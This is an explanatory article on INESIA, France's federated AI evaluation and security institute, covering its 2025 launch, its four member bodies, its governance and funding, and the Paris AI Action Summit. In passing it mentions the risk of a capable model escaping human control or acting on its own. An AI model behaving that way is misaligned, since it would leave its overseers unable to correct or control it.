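# INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security

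## What INESIA is and how France came to create it

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), in English the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, coordinates the French state's testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and its work on the security risks they pose. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a state centre that provides technical expertise to regulators of digital platforms. Two government offices steer it jointly: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security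 (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) in the economy ministry. INESIA has no legal personality, so in law it is an arrangement between its members.

INESIA's members were evaluating AI systems before the institute existed. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in language processing, image processing and robotics, over more than 15 years of work in the field. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, adds that Inria had held bilateral agreements with the other three members for several years, and had worked with them on AI evaluation and risks for over a year before the launch. In January 2025, France named this cooperation INESIA and put it under the direction of the SGDSN and the DGE.

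### AI safety institutes and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul

INESIA is France's version of an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. (Some of these institutes now use "security" in their names.) They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Their staff test models, develop testing methods and report their findings to ministers. The institutes are usually not regulators, so other authorities decide whether to restrict a model.

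Governments began founding such institutes around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including France, committed there to identifying and evaluating the risks of AI and to adopting governance measures based on those risks. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore all announced institutes before the end of the year, according to *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. France also signed an agreement at the summit under which a few governments could test the largest companies' models before release, but a government without its own testing staff could do little with that access.

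Institut Montaigne gave two reasons for a state to evaluate AI models. In countries without binding rules on AI, testing is a minimum safety net because it allows the authorities to step in when they judge a risk unacceptable. Test results also help lawmakers in countries with binding rules keep those rules in step with the technology, which was moving fast in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 outscored 80% of candidates on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American aptitude test for university applicants, while GPT-3 had outscored only 25%.

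The British and American governments concentrated on what frontier models might mean for national security, and at first imposed no governance measures in advance. The European Union chose to legislate, and on 9 December 2023 its negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which would require evaluation and risk management for the most powerful general-purpose models. France belonged to both groups, since it was a party to the Bletchley commitments and, as an EU member state, would have to apply the Act. French proposals therefore tended to give one body two different jobs, testing frontier models and helping companies comply with European law, and INESIA took on both.

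At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, France, the European Union and several other countries adopted the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and pledged to promote cooperation between them on safety research. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an article from the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, presents INESIA as a concrete step in line with that declaration. The declaration was a political text that set no deadline for creating institutes, and France created INESIA eight months later.

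### French proposals before INESIA

Institut Montaigne was already at work on the subject before Bletchley. In April 2023 its digital policy specialist, Milo Rignell, argued that Europe had fallen too far behind the United States and China to catch up easily in AI at large, and should specialise in AI that is safe and trustworthy. His note, Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), had ten recommendations, and an evaluation institute was not among them. Rignell wrote instead of a "future French AI regulator", which France would need in order to apply the AI Act. He wanted the regulator to:

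- oversee a pilot or trial audit of AI companies, with no penalties, before the Act took effect;
- run a regulatory sandbox with LNE, that is, a setting in which a company can test whether a new system complies with the law at limited legal risk;
- keep a reference database of AI failures, for which he cited the European database of civil aviation incidents as a precedent.

This regulator could be an existing body. Rignell mentioned the CNIL, the data protection authority, and suggested that ANSSI might share staff with it. His note proposed only one real power over developers. If a developer did not run what he called tests of generality, an official body, perhaps the CNIL, should be able to impose them. These tests establish how many kinds of task a system can do, and so whether the rules for general-purpose AI should cover it. The note otherwise treated the evaluation of general models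 as a research matter. Institut Montaigne proposed two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one for general performance and one for trustworthiness, at an estimated cost of €1 million.

By January 2024 three countries had announced institutes, and Rignell considered France late. In his second note he put evaluation first and proposed that France act in two stages. It would create an AI Evaluation Centre in the first half of 2024 from the people and organisations it already had, and Parliament would later turn the centre into a statutory AI authority.

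The centre would use the access agreed at Bletchley to test frontier models, and would inform the French security and intelligence services of what it learned about national security risks. It would also coordinate French strategy on technical standards for AI. Companies show compliance with the AI Act largely by following these standards, and the centre would support French AI companies through that process. Institut Montaigne estimated that the centre would need at least ten full-time posts for company support and forty to fifty for safety and cybersecurity evaluation. It suggested LNE as the host. LNE had about fifteen people evaluating AI at the time, and its legal status let it work with the state, companies and universities.

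The later authority was to keep the centre's staff, funding and tasks and also become a regulator. It would supervise general-purpose AI systems directly and help sectoral regulators with more specialised ones. European law may not have left much room for this, since the AI Act gave the evaluation of general-purpose models to a new AI Office inside the European Commission, as Rignell himself noted. His argument for the authority's legal form does not depend on that point, though. He wanted an independent administrative authority, created by law, and explicitly preferred this to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. He reasoned that governments want to stay at the front of AI development, so if more capable systems could not be built quickly without growing risks, a government would be tempted to play down the risks and cut spending on evaluation.

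Rignell took nuclear safety as a partial model. France had an independent regulator, the ASN, with a budget of €68 million, and a separate technical institute, the IRSN, with €288 million. Most of their combined budget went to research and evaluation, and the regulator relied on the institute's expertise. He granted that the comparison was limited, because AI in France had no dedicated infrastructure comparable to nuclear power's.

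The next proposal came from a body the government had set up. The AI Commission, under Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion, delivered its report on 13 March 2024 with 25 costed recommendations, which Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) list in full in *ChatGPT, et après ?*. Recommendation 24 was to equip France and Europe with a public and private "ecosystem" for evaluating AI systems, close to actual uses and to the latest technical developments. The Commission costed it at €15 million over five years, in a programme of €27 billion. That is €3 million a year, compared with the £100 million a year that Institut Montaigne reported for the British institute. The recommendation did not specify a single institution or any power to compel developers. This broad approach suited a country that already had evaluators in several places, and it left the choice of a lead body for later.

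LNE and Inria made part of that choice themselves on 23 May 2024, in the same week as the Seoul summit, when their heads signed a framework agreement for an "AI Evaluation" programme, to be run through an AI evaluation centre. LNE's *AI* (2024), its notice of the signing, describes research on security risks and on methods, protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models. The partners also planned new tests and testing facilities for companies and public administrations, with priority for systems that fall under the AI Act, as well as a recurring international evaluation campaign and certification of general-purpose models' performance on set tasks. The agreement gave them no legal powers and no means of examining a model whose developer refused, so they would depend on developers submitting models because they wanted the results. Still, it was the first step in the sequence that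 committed specific institutions to do the work.

*ChatGPT, et après ?* was the last French report on the subject before INESIA's launch. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin wrote it for the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, and filed it at the end of November 2024. They sharply criticised the state's management of AI. In their view, the national strategy still had no real leader, and the post of national AI coordinator had twice been vacant for months. They wrote only briefly about evaluation, noting that the evaluation centre had opened at LNE, which they saw as confirming LNE's important role in assessing models, in line with the AI Act's requirements.

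None of the titles of their 18 proposals mentions an institute for testing AI. In those titles, "evaluation" means checking the government's AI policy, a task the three wanted for their own parliamentary office. They also asked France to argue at the coming summit against an approach to AI focused exclusively on risks. Pressure for something like INESIA came much less from Parliament than from a think tank, the evaluators themselves and France's international commitments.

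### A seat in the network before an institute

France counted as a member of the international network of AI safety institutes before INESIA existed. In December 2024 the national AI coordinator, in an article for the news site ActuIA, described France as the only EU member state to belong to the network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute", although no French body had that title. The closest equivalent was the centre that LNE and Inria had agreed to set up in May, which was probably the practical basis for his claim.

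Sources on the launch describe France's place in the network differently. LNE wrote that France "joins" a network of ten institutes by creating INESIA, while the economy ministry, as quoted by Campus France, expected INESIA to let France "play a full role" in the network. The ministry's phrase fits the earlier evidence better, because France had already been taking part as a country and INESIA gave it a named body to send. The other participants included Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Commission took part in its own right.

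### The announcement and the three missions

INESIA was launched on 31 January 2025, according to Indiplomacy (2025) and two of the institute's own members, LNE and Inria. Some accounts place its creation in February, when most of the publicity appeared. Campus France, writing on 10 February, put the announcement at the start of the events held around the Paris summit from 6 to 11 February.

Chappaz presented the institute as a way to help people use AI with confidence. According to Campus France, the economy ministry reasoned that France wanted to support the development of AI and therefore needed tools to guarantee its security, especially in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the government's interministerial committee on AI, also lists INESIA among the resources for creating trust. It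 calls the institute a first in Europe, which is true at most within the European Union, because the British institute was more than a year older.

The government gave INESIA three missions:

- analysing systemic risks to national security;
- supporting the implementation of AI regulation;
- evaluating the performance and reliability of AI models.

LNE lists the same set in a different order, with "securing advanced models" in place of systemic risks to national security. The two phrases can refer to different work. Securing a model usually means protecting it against theft, tampering or misuse, while analysing systemic risks means studying what models could do to the country, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A laboratory that tests products might think of securing models and a defence secretariat of systemic risks, and the four members have skills for both.

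INESIA's regulatory mission is to help the authorities that apply the AI Act; it does not apply the Act itself. Its broadest mission covers performance and reliability, which matter for any AI system that someone might buy or depend on, including systems unrelated to national security. This was already LNE's line of work.

### What was proposed and what was created

INESIA resembles the evaluation centre proposed in Institut Montaigne's second note much more than the authority that was to follow it. Rignell wanted to bring scattered expertise together without adding another public entity, and the government did so without creating a new legal structure. Like the proposed centre, INESIA combines testing advanced models with help on European regulation. However, its missions leave out one of the centre's main tasks, coordinating French strategy on technical standards. Rignell had also expected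 researchers from the CNRS, the national research centre, and from the atomic energy commission's List institute to work alongside Inria, but the government chose ANSSI and PEReN as INESIA's other two members.

The larger difference from Rignell's proposal is who is in charge. He had proposed that LNE, a testing laboratory, coordinate the work and that Parliament later make the body independent. INESIA instead answers to the SGDSN and the DGE. Rignell had cited ANSSI, which is attached to the SGDSN, as an example of the attachment to government that an AI authority should avoid. ANSSI is now a member of INESIA.

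One practical argument for the government's choice is that it needed no vote in Parliament. Rignell himself had accepted that a statute would take too long and that France needed something in the meantime. Another is that a body studying threats to national security has to share findings with the defence and intelligence services, which is easier from inside the SGDSN than from an independent authority. But Rignell's objection still applies, because an evaluator that belongs to the government is less free to publish results the government would find inconvenient. The DGE, which co-directs INESIA, also has the job of helping French AI companies grow.

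## How the Paris summit presented AI risk, and where INESIA fitted

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, ten days after Chappaz announced INESIA. The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but it focused mainly on using and investing in AI. The government was presenting a new institute for testing AI at an event that gave the dangers of AI less attention than the earlier summits had.

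### From "safety" to "action"

The British hosts kept the Bletchley summit small and devoted it to safety. They capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. France's foreign ministry counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil society in its memo *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

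The summit programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, international governance, trustworthy AI, innovation and culture, and the future of work. Severe risks, such as the use of AI to make weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems, had no theme of their own. The foreign ministry wrote in a memo that France had tried to widen the subject "beyond risks". In the same memo, it called for ambitious international work on trust in AI, under which it listed "the most extreme risks" together with deepfakes, fraud and the theft of personal data.

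Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI Commission and was President Macron's envoy for the summit, explained the approach to deputies on 5 February. The organisers wanted to make AI concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate and education. They also had a clear economic aim, which was to win France and Europe international recognition in AI. According to the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Bouverot expected training and experimentation to demystify AI and reduce people's fears of it. She thought people who tried AI would see that it was a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks, not science fiction. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

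There was a reasonable case for a broader summit. Chappaz told the same committee in March that France had invited the whole world, including countries without AI companies, because it wanted to build a truly global system of governance. About thirty governments could agree on the dangers of frontier models at Bletchley, but most of the countries those models will affect were absent. CSIS noted that the larger format made consensus much harder to reach.

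The summit did little with the safety work that the earlier meetings had started. About 100 experts, coordinated by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had published the first International AI Safety Report a week earlier. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers sidelined these scientists. AI companies had also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme included no session to check whether they had. CSIS found that many had, but none presented its framework at the summit.

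Discussion of severe risks moved to the side events. One of these, on 11 February, was about the role of AI safety institutes. CeSIA, a French organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, arranged it with Sorbonne University. Sorbonne University's notice, *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025), lists the British institute, INESIA and the EU's AI Office as expected participants. INESIA thus had a place in the official programme, but at a side event.

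### The declaration and the two refusals

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and by May the French foreign ministry was counting 64 countries and international organisations. By any of these counts, the declaration had far more signatories than those from Bletchley, with 29, and Seoul, with 11.

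The declaration lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability and the future of work. Safety appears in the second, in a list of seven adjectives that ends with "safe, secure and trustworthy". One later paragraph deals directly with trust and safety. There the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on progress in both, praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and take note of the voluntary commitments launched at them. They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue working on transparency. They do not mention frontier models or AI safety institutes. CSIS concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That slightly overstates the case, but the declaration added nothing on severe risks to what governments had already agreed.

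The summit's more concrete results were in other fields. Governments and companies launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial €400 million. Its planned work includes making AI safety tools available. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also started a coalition on AI's environmental effects, which had nearly 140 partners by May.

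The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. A British government spokesperson, quoted by the Law Gazette, said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no official reason, but CSIS reported that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

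These objections differ, so the refusals do not support a single verdict on the text. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, blamed the refusals on the declaration's weakness. That matches the British explanation but not the American one, since nothing suggests that Washington wanted stronger commitments on risk. Campos and Touzet thought Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley, but its stated concern was national security, and within days it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

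### The €109 billion

In a speech on the evening of 10 February, Macron confirmed the summit's best-known figure, €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign investors. The largest part was €50 billion from MGX, an Emirati investment fund, for a campus and a data centre of up to one gigawatt. Another €6 billion was from Amazon. Chappaz later put the projects' total capacity at three to four gigawatts. These were plans for the coming years, and private companies would decide whether to carry them out.

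Macron argued that, relative to the size of each country, the sum was as large as Stargate-scale announcements in the United States. The transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), is mostly about talent, data centres, low-carbon electricity and speed. He promised to simplify the rules and to approve data centres as urgently as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He did not mention severe risks or INESIA, and he left "smart regulation" for the next day's meeting of heads of state and government. DW reported that in his closing address there he again favoured cutting red tape but also defended regulation as a condition of trustworthy AI.

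The opposition deputy Arnaud Le Gall objected that private investment on this scale, with only a small role for the state, was not a strategy. He worried about who would control the data centres and the data in them. Chappaz answered that France needed the computing capacity whoever paid for it.

### What the critics wanted

Many researchers and AI safety groups found the declaration too weak, but for different reasons. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wanted more on harms that AI already causes and on poorer countries' lack of computing power. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, thought that so many governments could agree only on a lowest common denominator. She told Davies (2025), for the Euronews article *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the signatories had committed only to more talks on fundamental rights. She was more positive about the plans to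 measure AI's energy use. Tegmark criticised the declaration over security threats, and his institute had urged countries not to sign.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems might be comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people. In the statement Anthropic published, he asked governments to make companies' safety plans transparent and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI systems acting on their own. He wanted outside evaluators to take part.

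Amodei's request is the most relevant to INESIA, because an AI safety institute exists largely to make such measurements. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it already had a safety plan and a duty to publish one would have been easier for it to meet than for some competitors. But outside tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and the argument for them does not depend on who makes it.

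The French AI safety groups had been closer to the preparations. CeSIA, founded in March 2024, reported before the summit that it was advising the government on a national AI evaluation laboratory, "the French AISI", and that the summit's expert consultation had cited its contribution 11 times. It was already worried that France's strong support for open-source AI would make misuse harder to control. Campos, of SaferAI, and Touzet called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management". They suggested splitting later summits into two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on its opportunities, so that a broad agenda would not crowd out discussion of governance.

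The New Delhi summit in February 2026, to which more than 80 countries sent delegations, was not centred on safety either. Its final declaration had seven pillars, called "chakras", and safe AI was one of them. CeSIA titled its account *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

### How the government presented INESIA

The government's fullest account of INESIA from the time of the summit is in the dossier that the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle issued on 6 February. Most of the dossier is about France's appeal to investors, its researchers and the use of AI in public services. François Bayrou, then prime minister, wrote in the foreword that AI arouses fears, distrust and legitimate reluctance, and that the French must "tame" it. He had in mind both education and a say for workers and unions in how AI is regulated and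 introduced. He also wrote that the state had to give itself the means to create trust, and he named INESIA for this purpose.

The main text has a similar order of priorities. It lists four aims for public investment: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use and, last, trustworthy AI. The chapter that describes INESIA begins with the productivity gains expected from AI, between 10% and 35% by 2030 depending on the sector. It then discusses the need for high standards of reliability in sensitive fields and presents the institute as one way to help meet that need. The passage gives no budget or staff numbers.

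Bayrou also called INESIA "a first in Europe", and the dossier's main text calls it the first European institute for AI evaluation and security. This is literally wrong, because the British institute was more than a year older. The dossier itself lists the United Kingdom as a member of the network that INESIA allows France to join.

It also lists the EU's AI Office, which makes the claim doubtful even within the European Union. The AI Office was having a code of practice drafted for developers of general-purpose models before INESIA existed. But the office belongs to the European Commission, and the claim may cover only national institutes. In that case, INESIA was the first of its kind in an EU member state. The dossier's next sentence gives a better argument for INESIA's originality, which is that it combines its three missions in one institute.

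### Two readings of INESIA's purpose

The government's own account makes INESIA part of an economic strategy. Its reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. France will gain from AI only if companies, public services and citizens use it widely.
2. Many of them will hold back as long as they distrust it.
3. Competent public testing gives them good reason to trust the systems that pass.
4. An institute that carries out such tests therefore helps the economy as well as protecting the public.

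On the day the summit opened, LNE also described public trust as fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI. INESIA's structure is consistent with this view, since the DGE, the enterprise directorate, co-directs it and one of its missions covers ordinary AI systems. The signatories of the Paris declaration likewise made trust and safety a condition of AI's benefits.

The weak point is the assumption that testing leads to trust. A test can change people's minds only if they hear of the result and believe the tester, so INESIA would have to publish its findings, including bad ones. Some evidence also suggests that the public wants more than reassurance. In a later OpinionWay poll, reported in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Safety, rights and ethics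 came first for 62%, and performance and innovation for 21%. CeSIA commissioned the poll and campaigns on the subject, and people who want slower development may still use AI every day, but the figures confirm the distrust that Bayrou described.

A more sceptical reading starts from the summit:

1. France had supported the creation of AI safety institutes at Seoul, and it was about to host the next summit.
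2. Its organisers played down severe risks, which suggests that the government did not regard them as urgent.
3. The government announced INESIA just before the guests arrived, and gave it no legal personality.
4. INESIA was therefore the least that France could do to honour Seoul without embarrassment.

De Giovanni (2025) wrote in *The AI Race*, a note for a law firm, that France had met its Seoul commitments by opening INESIA and co-chairing the summit. The timing also suggests a link between the institute and the summit. But the Seoul Declaration set no deadline, and France already had its seat in the international network. Inria and the other three members had also worked together before the announcement, so the government probably didn't invent INESIA for the summit. A sceptic could reply that, given this earlier cooperation, the announcement added little.

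Chappaz faced a version of this criticism on 18 March 2025, before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee. The deputy Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources INESIA would have, and whether it might end up as a small observatory with no weight against the information warfare of the great powers. Chappaz gave no figure. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she defended pooling existing institutes as pragmatic because it avoided the cost of an additional body. She said these institutes could already assess the security and transparency of models and their compliance with the AI Act, and that INESIA belonged to an international effort in which safety institutes share good practice.

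Later in the hearing she also defended the summit. She said it had put security at the heart of the discussion, even though it was not called a "safety summit" like its predecessors. (Only the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its name.) She was answering a question about terrorism and organised crime, and by security she meant protection against people who misuse AI. She added that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses are. This does not address critics' fear that a capable model might escape human control without anyone intending harm. It is also hard to reconcile with INESIA's own work, since there would be less reason to test a model before anyone uses it if all the danger lay in the use.

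Her answer about resources fits both readings. A government that believes in evaluation may still prefer to build on four competent bodies, and one that only wants to be represented at international meetings would make the same choice because it costs little. INESIA's later conduct is better evidence. If it was meant to support adoption, the government would probably add staff and money as AI spreads, and INESIA would publish results that a hospital or a company could use when choosing a system. If France only wanted to honour its Seoul commitment, INESIA's members would probably continue their earlier work under a new name, and their joint activity would happen mostly around summits and network meetings.

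Sustained testing for severe risks would count against the sceptical reading. It would also show that the economic account was incomplete, because few buyers of office software need to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The strongest evidence would be a published unfavourable result for an important French model. Such a result would hurt a company that the DGE is supposed to help and would not improve France's standing at a summit, so INESIA would have little reason to publish it unless it took evaluation seriously.

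## An institute made of other institutes

INESIA is a federated institute, which means that it coordinates the staff and budgets of existing bodies instead of having its own. The people who do its work remain employees of ANSSI, Inria, LNE or PEReN, with the same contracts and managers as before. The Cour des comptes, in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), notes that the government united the four members "without creating a new legal structure". (The Cour des comptes is France's national audit court.)

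### What INESIA can do in its own name

In French law, a body needs legal personality to own property, sign contracts, employ people or appear in court. The State has it, and so does a public establishment such as a university. A government department does not, and acts in the name of the State. The SGDSN, the DGE, ANSSI and PEReN are parts of the State, while Inria and LNE are public establishments. A company that deals with INESIA is therefore dealing with up to three legal persons: the State, Inria and LNE.

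The entries in this table are inferences from those general rules of administrative law.

| Act | Can INESIA do it in its own name? | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract, for example for access to a model | No | The State, Inria or LNE, or several of them together |
| Recruit staff | No | One of the members, under its own rules |
| Hold a budget | No | The State, Inria or LNE can set money aside for INESIA's work |
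| Publish a report | Yes, since it only needs a name on the cover | The bodies behind the report remain responsible in law |
| Be sued | No | A claimant would sue the State, Inria or LNE, depending on which had acted |

Contracts matter most for a testing institute, because a developer that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model will want a confidentiality agreement. Inria's signature does not bind the State, so an agreement with Inria alone would not cover ANSSI's staff. The three legal persons can sign together, but the developer would then have to negotiate with more parties.

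The government could have given INESIA legal personality without a vote in Parliament by making it a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a joint entity that public bodies found by an agreement the State approves. Such an entity can recruit, sign contracts and hold a budget. ANSSI helped to set one up in 2017 to assist victims of cyberattacks. The wish to avoid a parliamentary vote therefore explains why the government did not create a statutory authority, but not why it chose a form with no legal personality. Cost is a more likely reason for that choice, since a joint entity needs a founding agreement, a director and accounts, and Chappaz had defended pooling existing institutes as the cheaper option.

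### The two steering offices

The SGDSN coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. Nicolas Roche, its head at the time, first appeared before the deputies' defence committee in November 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2025). The Sénat put the SGDSN's payment credits for 2026 at €318 million, up €23 million. That sum also funds ANSSI and other security services, so it doesn't show how much the SGDSN could spend on testing AI. The SGDSN brings INESIA knowledge of threats to the country, some of it classified, and experience in getting ministries to work together.

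The DGE handles industrial and digital policy within the economy ministry. The national AI coordinator works there with a team that the Cour des comptes called very small, essentially one deputy. The DGE knows the French AI companies and helps direct the AI spending of France 2030, which Inria (2025) describes as a five-year, €54 billion investment plan.

### The four members

ANSSI and PEReN are each a *service à compétence nationale*, a State service that carries out operational tasks for the whole country. ANSSI is much larger, with more than 600 staff. ANSSI (2026) lists four sites, two in Paris, one in the business district of La Défense and one in Rennes. The government created the agency in 2009 under the authority of the SGDSN, according to the Assemblée nationale, which heard its director general, Vincent Strubel, in the 2025–26 session. ANSSI's staff know how attackers break into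 computer systems and how to stop them.

PEReN has only about twenty specialists, most of them data scientists. It answers to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, and the DGE manages its administration and finances. Its staff write software and analyse data for regulators that have few such experts of their own.

Inria is a public research institute under the ministries for research and industry. It has more than 200 research teams, most of them shared with universities, and can develop tests where no sound method exists yet. The State has also put it in charge of an agency that steers national research programmes in digital technology. According to Inria, Fabien Le Voyer is responsible for the agency's AI programme.

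LNE is a public establishment too, but an industrial and commercial one, under the ministry for industry. It sells testing, calibration and certification to companies, and since 2021 it has offered a certificate for the way a company develops its AI systems. It contributes laboratories and long experience in making reproducible measurements. Its AI evaluation team was still small at the start of 2024, as Institut Montaigne noted.

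The SGDSN has direct authority over only one member, ANSSI. The economy ministry has some control over the other three, over PEReN through the DGE, which manages it, and over LNE and Inria through the industry portfolio. LNE and Inria, however, have their own boards and executives. A ministry can influence them through appointments, funding and agreed objectives, but it cannot direct their engineers' daily work as the head of an ordinary institute could.

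### Who decides

The SGDSN and the DGE have to agree on what INESIA does. Neither the government's launch dossier nor the audit report names a director or explains how the two offices settle disagreements. The French prime minister's office normally arbitrates between ministries, so a serious dispute would probably go there, though that process is cumbersome for deciding which model to test first.

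The same two documents do not give a headcount for INESIA or specify how much of their time the members' staff should spend on it. They also leave open who may publish or withhold a result. The last omission matters because the members could easily disagree. LNE might want to publish an error rate that ANSSI considers useful to attackers, or the DGE might ask for a delay while a French company corrects a fault.

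INESIA's members do some of the planning. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, presents Inria's €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation as a "scientific roadmap". A research programme sets questions for scientists over several years, but a ministry would also want to know which models INESIA plans to test and when.

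The members can also work together without using INESIA's name. On 7 February 2025, a week after the launch, ANSSI presented *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, an analysis of how attackers can exploit AI systems. Inria, LNE and PEReN co-signed it, each in its own name, as did the data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 international partners. INESIA did not sign, although all four of its members did. The partners had probably settled the list of signatories before the launch, so this is weak evidence about how INESIA works, but it does show that the members could produce a joint document without a common institute.

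### The money and the audit

The Cour des comptes audited the national AI strategy and published its report in November 2025. It found that €36 million of France 2030 money had been set aside for the evaluation and security of models, to be carried out by creating INESIA. This is more than twice what the AI Commission had proposed for evaluation in 2024.

By 30 June 2025 the government had not spent any of it or made a binding commitment to give any to a recipient. It also had not chosen an operator, the organisation that distributes France 2030 money and manages the contracts. The national research agency and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, are among the operators for other parts of the AI strategy. INESIA could not be the operator or receive the money directly because it has no legal personality.

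INESIA's €36 million was part of a €221 million package for trustworthy, energy-saving and embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices such as vehicles). The government had committed all €185 million in the package's other six budget lines, so the only uncommitted money was INESIA's.

This was probably not as bad as it looks, because INESIA was only five months old on 30 June and money had moved slowly in other parts of the strategy too. The largest item, a group of university centres called IA Clusters, received its first commitments three years after it was announced. The auditors blamed such delays on the complicated governance of France 2030. The plan's executive committee and then the prime minister must approve any investment decision above €15 million, which takes several months. INESIA's €36 million would exceed that threshold if the government treated it as a single decision. Still,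 INESIA depended in its first months on what its members could spare from their other budgets. It is unclear whether Inria's €13.5 million programme, which came later, draws on the same money.

The auditors were more critical of the strategy's governance as a whole. More than twenty organisations had helped run its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and their roles were not always clearly defined. Governance in the second phase had "remained complex", despite some improvements. The auditors recommended replacing the national coordinator with a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025. The new office would control the interministerial AI budget and have authority over the bodies that carry out the policy.

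The auditors did not explain how this secretariat would relate to INESIA. It could settle disputes between the SGDSN and the DGE, or it could become a third office whose agreement INESIA needs. They also suggested that the national advisory council on AI should have a section for evaluators, whose members would include regulators, certifiers and test centres. LNE, at least, would fit that description, so the section could repeat some of INESIA's discussions.

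The auditors wrote little about INESIA itself. They counted it among France's achievements, noting that no other EU member state in the international network was setting up an AI safety institute. Some 25 pages later, they asked the government to give practical effect to "certain initiatives such as INESIA". The two statements are compatible, since France had founded the institute but had not yet funded it. The auditors finished their main inquiries in May 2025, so their assessment covers INESIA's first few months. In a later written question to the AI minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the report's findings with the government's announcements, including the investment figure from the Paris summit.

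### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal personality either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its contracts are the government's contracts. Unlike INESIA, it has its own leadership, staff and budget. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, which is about twice INESIA's entire France 2030 allocation.

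The British institute also adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary, and in 2025 it advertised posts at up to £145,000 a year in total. INESIA cannot make such an offer because it has no posts to fill. LNE, as a commercial establishment, employs most of its staff under private labour law and can negotiate pay more freely than ANSSI, PEReN or Inria, which hire within public-sector pay rules. Two people working on the same INESIA test could therefore earn quite different salaries. The Cour des comptes found that private companies' pay made it hard to attract AI specialists to academic careers, which is a problem for Inria in particular.

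Institut Montaigne's proposal for an evaluation centre with fifty to sixty full-time posts is a better basis for comparison than the members' total headcount, because most of their employees do not evaluate AI. If each post cost €120,000 a year, sixty would cost €7.2 million a year, or €36 million over five years, before the cost of computing. France has therefore set aside enough for a serious team, though a much smaller one than the British institute's.

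### A request from a ministry

The effects of the federated form are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that the health ministry wants hospital doctors to use a language model to summarise patient records, and asks INESIA whether the model is safe to deploy. Given the structure, the request would probably go through these steps:

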